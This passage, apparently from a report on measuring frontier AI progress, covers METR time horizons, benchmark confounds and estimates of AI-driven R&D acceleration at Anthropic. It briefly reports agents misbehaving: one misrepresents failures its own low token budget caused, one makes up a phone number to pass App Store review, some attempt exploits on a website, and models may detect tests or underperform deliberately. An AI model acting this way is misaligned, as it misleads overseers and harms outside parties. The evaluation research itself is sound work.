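By February 2026, the larger suite had few tasks left that the leading models failed. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated at more than eight hours at least once. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours but does not take that figure literally. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that models would take about 16 months to cover at version 1.1's rate.

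Small decisions in the analysis also began to matter more. In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) reports that the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on older ones. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

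Mythos Preview was the last model on the version 1.1 chart. The chart covers only GPT-5.3 Codex, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 of the eight flagships that OpenAI and Anthropic opened to the public between February and July 2026. METR lists GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 among the models it had not measured. METR has limited capacity and gives priority to evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. It also publishes a result only once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can defend. A model's absence from the chart therefore doesn't show whether it is weak or strong, and it may still be waiting to be evaluated.

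METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models from version 1.0, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. The points for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the long-run chart still come from the old suite.

### How reliable the human hours are

The horizon can be no more accurate than the human times it is based on, and those are least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 estimated at eight hours or more. The measured times may also be too long or too short. METR thinks they are probably too long, because its contractors know less about a task than someone who does similar work every day. But METR also leaves out failed attempts, such as a person giving up after ten hours, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that this pushes the times down.

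ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much these problems matter by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every task really took twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon would double but the growth rate would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, METR might have given the hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, which would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

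METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, dropped this assumption and re-analysed the version 1.1 data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Like the Epoch index, their main method estimates each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures across models. They then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time, requiring only that difficulty never fall as time increases.

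The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For the models in the data, a typical 20-minute task was barely harder than a typical 3-minute one. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. For each GPT-4 model in the table above, both of the horizons METR has given fall in this flat stretch.

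The new method predicted results on held-out tasks better than a version of METR's formula on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and some of these models' revised horizons lie outside METR's original margins of error. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each model's estimated ability instead of its horizon, and rescaled the numbers to fit METR's chart, the two sets of points were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart seems to be a good record of how much more capable the models have become on these tasks, even where the number of minutes is misleading. The re-analysis matters more for forecasts, because the longest tasks in the data take people about 30 hours and the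 relationship may not stay straight beyond that. If it has another flat stretch, for example between one week and one month, a model could cross it with little real improvement.

### Version 2 and tasks that need judgment

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced the second version of METR's task suite on 20 November 2026, adding tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the first. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on coverage by The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

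A doubling time of 3.6 months means the horizon grows about ten times a year, compared with 3.3 times in the original estimate. The new rate is faster than version 1.1's rate for models released since 2023 but slower than its rate for models released since 2024, so version 2 is not in itself evidence of a further speed-up. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, as were most of those for the longest tasks in version 1.1.

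All of these horizons are based on tasks whose results a program can check. Developers can also train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that succeed. This training is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. A model could therefore improve quickly on METR's chart and much more slowly at work that is harder to judge.

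For this reason METR also gave models tasks that call for judgment and bear on AI research. In one, the models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. However, METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas a year earlier it had rated models "clearly below the bar". Apparently METR can judge a design roughly competent and still not want to use it.

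In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used this type of test when it evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release. METR (2026) lists five tasks in that evaluation, including a collection of rated conceptual arguments. Checking a model's answer against a rating is easy, but the rating is someone's judgment, so a low score may partly reflect reasonable disagreement. There is much less room for disagreement when a model fails a software test.

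METR draws the same distinction in its recent reviews of individual flagships. In November METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on "verifiable tasks". It based this judgment mainly on a version of a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic.

METR has few judgment tasks so far, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve on them. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the new version, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is progress, but it has no unit, so nobody can use it to calculate a doubling time or predict when a model will produce an evaluation that METR would want to run.

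## Why a score difference between two releases can mislead

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Neither company had tested its model against the other's, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, and independent tests did not agree on a winner. Anyone comparing the two had to rely on scores that different people had obtained in different ways.

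Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, puts everything a score depends on into one formula. Slightly simplified, it reads:

score = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Here θ is the model's underlying ability on the day of the test, and h is a particular version of a benchmark, which turns that ability into a score. The score also depends on p, the prompt and scaffold, on r, the computing budget, and on j, the judge or scoring rule. The last term, ε, is chance. Costa uses the formula only as a checklist and doesn't try to estimate the terms. If a new release scores five points more than the last one, greater ability may explain all of the gain, or none of it if the tester changed the scaffold or raised the computing budget between the two tests.

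### Effort and token budgets

The computing budget is the easiest of these to change, since most flagships have an effort setting. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) compared 34 models' published scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. A straight line fitted to the data predicts a science score of about 87% for a model that scores 80% on coding. When testers raised GPT-5.4's effort from standard to "xhigh", its science score rose by 7.8 points relative to that line, with its parameters unchanged. For comparison, the top five coding scores in the same data were within 1.3 points of one another.

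Claude Fable 5.2's lead on the Artificial Analysis index also depended on a large token budget. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that the model wrote 275 million tokens across the index's nine sets of tests, almost four times the median for other models. It might not still come first if it were limited to shorter answers.

A higher score doesn't always come from a larger budget, though. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model operates a computer. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The newer model took roughly half as long, so extra time cannot explain its lead.

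A token limit can also make a capable model look incapable, because a model that runs out of tokens while reasoning returns no answer and scores zero. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

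### Scaffolds and the best of several set-ups

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural designs and animations, and human evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Center had also introduced a stronger scaffold, so the two figures don't show how much of the sixfold rise came from better models. The newer results are safer to compare with each other because they all used the stronger scaffold. Among them, Fable 5 was well ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, at 8.3%, and GPT-5.5, at 6.3%.

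OpenAI's launch chart for GPT-6 Astra had a similar problem. It showed the model's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, achieved with the scaffold that preserved its reasoning between requests, beside older models' scores. MindStudio, a software company, points out that the older models were tested under less favourable conditions, but accepts that the scaffold may be a fair test of Astra itself if OpenAI's products normally preserve reasoning in the same way.

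Developers often try several configurations and publish the best result, as OpenAI did with effort levels for Astra. This raises the score even if all the configurations are equally good. Suppose chance typically moves each run's score up or down by three points. The best of five equally good configurations will then score about 3.5 points too high on average, while a rival tested once gets no such advantage. To avoid this, a tester can choose the configuration using practice tasks and publish its score on a separate set of tasks.

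### When the test itself changes

Testers also replace the benchmarks. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, list SWE-bench, ARC-AGI, Terminal Bench and METR's time horizon among those that gained a successor within two years. When METR moved from version 1.0 of its task suite to version 1.1, its estimates fell for old models and rose for recent ones. Costa measured the overall effect by fitting a line to seven systems that had a horizon under both versions:

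log₂(new horizon) = a + 1.206 × log₂(old horizon)

If the slope were exactly 1, the new version would have multiplied every horizon by the same factor, and growth rates would be the same under both versions. With a slope of 1.206, a twofold difference between two models' horizons under version 1.0 becomes a difference of about 2.3 times (2^1.206) under version 1.1, and a tenfold difference becomes one of about 16 times.

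The same stretching shortens the doubling time. METR's estimate was 165 days under version 1.0 and 131 days under version 1.1. Dividing 165 by 1.206 gives 137, so the change of test could account for most of the apparent speed-up. The slope does not show which version's rate is more accurate.

The slope's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so a doubling under the old version could correspond to anything from just over a doubling to a 2.6-fold rise under the new one. Leaving out any one of the seven systems gives a slope between 1.126 and 1.275. Costa also treated the old horizons as exact, and ignoring errors in them usually makes the estimated slope too small. Costa estimates that METR would need about 31 systems measured under both versions to reliably detect a 10% departure from a slope of 1.

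The size of a score difference can also depend on the scale. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with more answer options. Among six systems tested on both, a ten-point difference on MMLU corresponded to about 13 points on MMLU-Pro. But when Costa converted the percentages to log-odds, as the Epoch index does, the slope was 0.976, so differences were nearly the same size on both tests. Six systems are too few to show that the tests are equivalent on that scale.

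### Leaked answers, cheating and suspicion

Benchmark questions sometimes appear in a model's training data, either word for word or as close paraphrases. This contamination tends to favour newer releases, because their training data usually run to a later date and the questions have had longer to spread. One remedy is to test models on material that has never been public. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses ten tasks from private code that the company licensed from other businesses. Fable 5.1, working in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. Amin lists 80.8% for the older Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, which uses public code. This gap is not a measure of contamination, because the private tasks may be harder.

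A better check is to compare a model's scores on exposed and unexposed questions from the same test, as Epoch did with FrontierMath, some of whose problems OpenAI could see. But even unexposed questions may closely resemble those used in training, and Kapoor and colleagues note that leading platforms for testing AI agents are also used to train them.

Models can also pass a test by cheating, and Kapoor and colleagues found that this is common when agents run without supervision. In their 2026 experiment, an agent was asked to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but it made up a phone number for Apple's review process. A program that checked only whether the app was in the store would have given it full marks. Cheating distorts comparisons most when testers handle it differently. If a model passes 60 out of 100 tasks but cheats on eight of those 60,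 a tester who accepts the eight passes will report 60%, and one who counts them as failures will report 52%.

Models may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. An artificial scenario can contain clues, such as a password left in a suspiciously convenient place, and a more capable model is more likely to notice them. This matters much more for tests of conduct than for mathematics problems, where the correct answer is the same whatever the model suspects, although a model could deliberately do badly. Suppose an old model behaves well in 95% of scenarios and its successor in 99%. The successor may be better behaved, or it may be better at recognising tests. Testers can look for signs of suspicion in a model's written reasoning, but finding none does not prove that the model took the scenario to be real.

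### The judge and the date

OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of long professional tasks, for human experts to grade. Kapoor and colleagues point out that people commonly report results from GDPval-AA instead, in which a language model grades the answers. The tasks are the same, but experts may notice faults that an AI judge misses, so the two sets of scores are not interchangeable. According to research that Costa cites, switching AI judges can also change the scores of the same answers.

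The date of a test matters most when the model can use the internet during it. Someone may have published a solution since the previous model was tested, and the new model may find that solution online. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn that results from the same test repeated a year later are no longer strictly comparable.

### How few measurements fit together

Costa originally set out to forecast AI milestones, partly from the computing power used to train models. That requires systems with both a training-compute estimate and a capability score. Costa collected public records on 62 systems up to 12 August 2026 and found very few with both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon:

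| | Closed systems (27) | Open-weight systems (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Training-compute estimate | 8 | 35 |
| METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| Both | 7 | 0 |

None of the closed systems released in 2026 had a compute estimate, so all seven systems with both a compute estimate and a time horizon are older. Nobody can tell from this record whether compute predicts time horizons for open-weight models, or whether any past relationship still holds for the 2026 flagships. The gaps also depend on what developers disclose and which models METR chooses to test, so they aren't random.

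The evidence also comes mostly from one source. METR's version 1.1 measurements supply 52 of the record's 71 substantive quantitative entries, or 73%. METR's 26 systems each have a 50% and an 80% horizon, which would account for all 52. Each system's two horizons come from the same curve, so they are not independent evidence. Sixteen sources contributed to the record, but Costa calculates that its entries are as concentrated as if they came equally from just under two.

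One author selected the sample behind these figures, largely to attempt an analysis of compute and capability. A sample chosen for that purpose was bound to contain many METR horizons, so the 73% is weak evidence about AI research in general. The selection is less likely to explain the lack of compute estimates for recent closed flagships, because developers have generally not published compute figures for them.

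### Old models in new papers

Academic papers often test models that are well behind the current flagships. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 records dated from January 2022 to April 2026. They used a language model to help identify 18,574 papers that tested named language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law or coding. For each paper with enough data, they compared the ECI of the strongest model tested with that of the best model publicly available at the time of testing.

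The median gap was 10.45 points, or about nine months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year, and it was growing by about four points a year. In this analysis, 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025 had tested nothing stronger than GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. But most papers do not say when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed a date 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months.

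The difference may arise because researchers who record the date also tend to use better models, or because the assumed dates are too late. If a team ran its tests a year before publication, the 180-day assumption means comparing its model with others released up to six months after the tests. The main analysis also treats "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 when a paper gives no version, and a more careful reading based on dates reduces the median gap to 9.01 points. The evidence for a lag is strong, but its size is much less certain.

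Many papers also leave out the settings. Only 21% of full papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode said whether it was on. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of all the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. They imagine a study of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, without tools or reasoning. If it does badly at diagnosing patients, the abstract may say that language models fail at diagnosis, and a newspaper may then say the same of AI as a whole. A current flagship might also fail the test. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, and they stress that using an old model does not make a result wrong.

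### Benchmark scores and real work

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the Epoch index. But in Epoch's November 2026 test on tasks from its own staff, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, or 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

In an earlier round in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart. Human graders marked the results against the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues still count that as failure because a manager would have rejected every piece of their work or sent it back for changes. The models may also have met the easier requirements first. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

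The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgment. When Hong and colleagues asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic in Epoch's style and gave it many examples, it produced a cluttered chart where a human designer had made a simple one.

Seventeen points is a large gap, but these averages come from few tasks. On a set of 11, a single task that goes from no marks to full marks moves the average by nine points. The rounds are also hard to compare. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. If testers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average can stay the same while the models improve. The two scores of 65% therefore do not show that OpenAI's model made no progress between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

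Another test of professional work gave the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they considered it weak at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to be most valuable, while Epoch used its own staff's work. Both sets of tasks are realistic, but neither ranking would necessarily hold for an accountant or a hospital.

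### One correct answer or sixteen

A single average can also hide how consistent a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people find easy. In one, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

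From the six answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated how often four attempts drawn from them would include at least one correct answer, and how often all four would be correct:

| Correct answers out of six | Average score | At least one of four correct | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |

A model that gets five out of six right could therefore have a published score of 100%, 83% or 33%, depending on the rule. The strictest measure in the study multiplies the last column across the four variants, so a model needs 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on this measure, and the spread between them grew from about two points to 12.

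Part of the fall is arithmetic. A model that was right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The leading models did much better than that because their errors are concentrated in certain groups of questions, and they get most other groups right every time. If someone uses a model for one routine task, its reliability therefore depends heavily on which kind of group that task resembles.

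People would not find this standard easy either. On the first question of each group, individual people were right 91% of the time, even though the study kept only questions that at least three out of four people had solved. Kelly and colleagues also deliberately kept only questions that at least one AI model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so the results don't show how often models fail at simple tasks in everyday use. Of the 18 models in the final test, 16 came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so at most two could have been at a disadvantage from having been on that panel.

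An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, marked the answers. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 check the answers marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct. That check could not catch wrong answers that the judge had marked right.

Visual questions accounted for 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning helped much less on these than on text questions. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes a harder visual test with 85 questions, many about counting shapes, regions or loops. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 10.6%, the best of six models. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, although it led the Epoch index that summer.

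### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can understate capability as well as overstate it. An agent may be blocked by a website's bot check or run out of budget, and the benchmark records a failure even though the agent could have done the work. They propose supplementing benchmarks with "open-world evaluations", in which an agent attempts one long, realistic task and people may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test. Researchers then read the record of what the agent did instead of relying on a single score.

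The App Store experiment was the first in Kapoor and colleagues' planned series. The agent needed one avoidable intervention because it lost track of where it had stored some login details. The run cost about $1,000. Writing the app accounted for only about $25, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. A pass-or-fail benchmark would have recorded none of these details. The results suggest that app stores should prepare for large numbers of automated submissions. The researchers told Apple about the results four weeks before making them public.

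Tests that give AI agents long tasks are expensive and difficult to repeat. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which Claude agents built a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One run on a large task in MirrorCode, Epoch's test of rebuilding software, cost $2,600 and took 19 days, according to *The Epoch Brief* of June 2026. Agents with internet access can also affect outsiders. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident report about agents that attempted exploits on Epoch's website during another organisation's evaluation.

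A single success is also weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. By the usual statistical standard, one success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world evaluations can't reliably rank models, since two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do. Readers also have to trust the experimenters to judge which events mattered and how much their own help contributed. These evaluations are most useful for showing that something has become possible, which may give companies and governments time to prepare before it becomes common.

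### What a sound comparison would report

A sound comparison of two releases would give both models the same version of a test under the same conditions. The testers would report the exact models, the date, the scaffold and tools, the effort level, the token limit and the judge. If they tried several configurations, they would publish all the results or explain how they chose one in advance. They would also say how they checked for cheating and leaked questions. Many of these items appear in the list Costa recommends for forecasts. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a similar 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for academic papers.

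Testing two models under the same conditions can still be unfair, because a scaffold built for one model may suit another badly. Testers can run both models in a common scaffold to learn more about the models themselves, and again in each developer's own scaffold to learn more about the products people use.

Testers should also publish results for each question, because the same difference in averages can be strong or weak evidence depending on how many questions the models answered differently. Suppose two models answer 200 questions and one gets eight more right, a lead of four percentage points. If they differ on only eight questions and the leader is right on all of them, chance would produce such a one-sided result less than 1% of the time. If they differ on 20 questions and the leader is right on 14, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time.

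When a test changes, testers need to run some of the same models, covering a wide range of ability, on both versions. For real work, they should report the average mark, how often a result was good enough to use without correction, and how consistently the model achieved that. They should also give the cost. Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task on the Artificial Analysis index. At that rate, running it six times on a 100-task test would cost about $16,000, so many testers will have to choose between more tasks and more repetitions.

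## Whether progress has sped up, and what forecasters conclude

Claude Fable 5.2 scored six points higher on the public Epoch index than the line fitted to earlier models predicted. Progress may have sped up, or this one model may have been unusually good. Analysts usually test for a speed-up by fitting two straight lines to index scores over time, one up to a chosen date, called the break point, and one after it. They then divide the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means the pace did not change, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled.

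### Why the break point matters

Suppose a developer's best models gained 14 points a year until the newest one, which came out six points above the old line. To keep the arithmetic simple, the second line here runs straight from the old line at the break point to the newest model:

| Break point | Rise since then | Later slope, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months before the newest model | 20 points | 20 | 1.4 |
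| 6 months before | 13 points | 26 | 1.9 |
| 2 months before | 8.3 points | 50 | 3.6 |

All three ratios reflect the same six-point jump, spread over periods of different lengths. If the developer's next model falls back to the old trend line, a new fit will bring the ratio close to 1 again.

Analysts can reduce their freedom to choose where a trend breaks by estimating the break from the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares seven shapes of trend, including a single straight line, a line with one break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several curves. It chooses between the unbroken line and the broken one using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit but penalises each extra parameter, so the broken line is preferred only if it fits a good deal better.

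Estimates of how much progress has sped up depend on the method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best ECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after April 2024 as before. When Epoch fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, scores rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others, or 2.3 times as fast. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration, with growth 1.4 times as fast from October 2024. All three analyses agree that progress sped up in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. The debate in late 2026 is about whether it has sped up again, and whether AI itself is now the cause.

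### Anthropic's index in April 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI) and reported a slope ratio for it. The fit covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few tests and models connect the internal scores to the public ones, so AECI has its own scale. For the trend, Anthropic takes each model's best score at any effort level and keeps only models that set a new company record.

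Anthropic tried placing the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and found that the slope after the break was 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope before it. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, but this larger increase depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, which was released only two months after Opus 4.6.

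Nine days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. Its system card compares Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview with a trend line through the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the line, or five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was about one point above it, or less than four weeks ahead, which is within the margin of error.

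Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio, because it scored below Mythos Preview and so set no record. Counting only record-setting models makes sense for tracking a company's best model, but it also keeps models with lucky scores and drops those with disappointing ones. This matters when the later line has only two or three points.

Mythos Preview's score was also imprecise, because most of the benchmarks in the fit were too easy for it. When Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, the model's error bars were large. Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have given more or less weight to the model's strengths. It also recalculated the index as it would have looked at each earlier release, to check whether every new model seems like a break in the trend when it first appears.

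### Why Anthropic credited people

Anthropic tracks the slope because one of its capability thresholds concerns AI that greatly accelerates AI research, for example by doubling the pace of progress. The slope is more useful for ruling this out than for confirming it. If overall progress has not accelerated, AI cannot be accelerating it much, but an acceleration could also come from more staff, more computing power or a good idea.

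In April Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused a doubling. It interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, who said that the models available at the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support in public, because the details were commercially sensitive. It added that any AI help in building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier, weaker models. In the first weeks of internal use, staff had credited the new model with several major research contributions, but on inspection these turned out to be smaller than they first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had worked reliably on an idea that a person had supplied.

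On average, technical staff also estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It thought that doubling the pace of progress this way would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or around 40-fold. In a separate survey of 18 staff, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

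Anthropic's standard research tasks could no longer help decide the matter. A model that failed them clearly lacked the skills to speed up research, but Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, beat the thresholds Anthropic had set for top human performance. Anthropic said it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

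In August Anthropic let METR investigate from inside the company whether progress had sped up. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

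METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one method. When METR varied the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

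Bot Mutiny also reports a ratio of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the difference, METR suggested that the index may have understated the capability of Anthropic's earlier models, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The first explanation would mean that Anthropic's own ratio is too high. If the later slope is 29 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier slope of about 15, and an earlier slope of 21 would lower the ratio to 1.4.

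METR concluded overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This judgment was a little broader than the index result, and METR said it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

### AI's own share of the speed-up

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. On this reading, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

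The public evidence for this share is thin. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence and that Anthropic's staff disagreed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. In informal Slack polls, some staff put their speed-up from AI as high as 12 times, but METR gave these estimates little weight because people had answered without much thought. METR also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life".

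Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help researchers to double overall progress. She took no part in her METR colleagues' assessment and has not seen the unredacted report. Her argument starts from the two sources of progress, more training compute and better software. If software normally supplies a share s of progress and now improves x times as fast, while compute grows as before, then:

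overall pace = (1 − s) + s × x

For overall progress to double its normal pace while other sources of progress stay the same, software progress must run at 1 + 1/s times its normal pace, where s is the share of progress that software normally supplies. That multiple is 3 if software supplies half of progress, and 2.5 if it supplies two-thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

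Software progress requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that growth in experimental compute has not sped up. The speed of progress then depends on the square root of labour, so software progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so even more labour is needed. She estimates the total increase at about ten times, with wide uncertainty, and notes that this is close to the 12 times from the staff polls.

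The match is less reassuring given Anthropic's April estimate that doubling progress takes a 40-fold gain in productivity. If the estimate is right, a 12-fold gain is far too small. So either extra research labour speeds up progress much more than Anthropic estimated, or AI accounts for less of the acceleration than METR guesses. The published evidence does not show which is true.

### What the public could not see

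METR says Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to avoid helping other AI developers. METR also says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement. Bot Mutiny lists algorithmic progress, bottlenecks and forecasts among the subjects METR could not describe. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions, and disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic.

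Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. "Not yet two" and "about two" both describe 1.97 fairly, but they give readers very different impressions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

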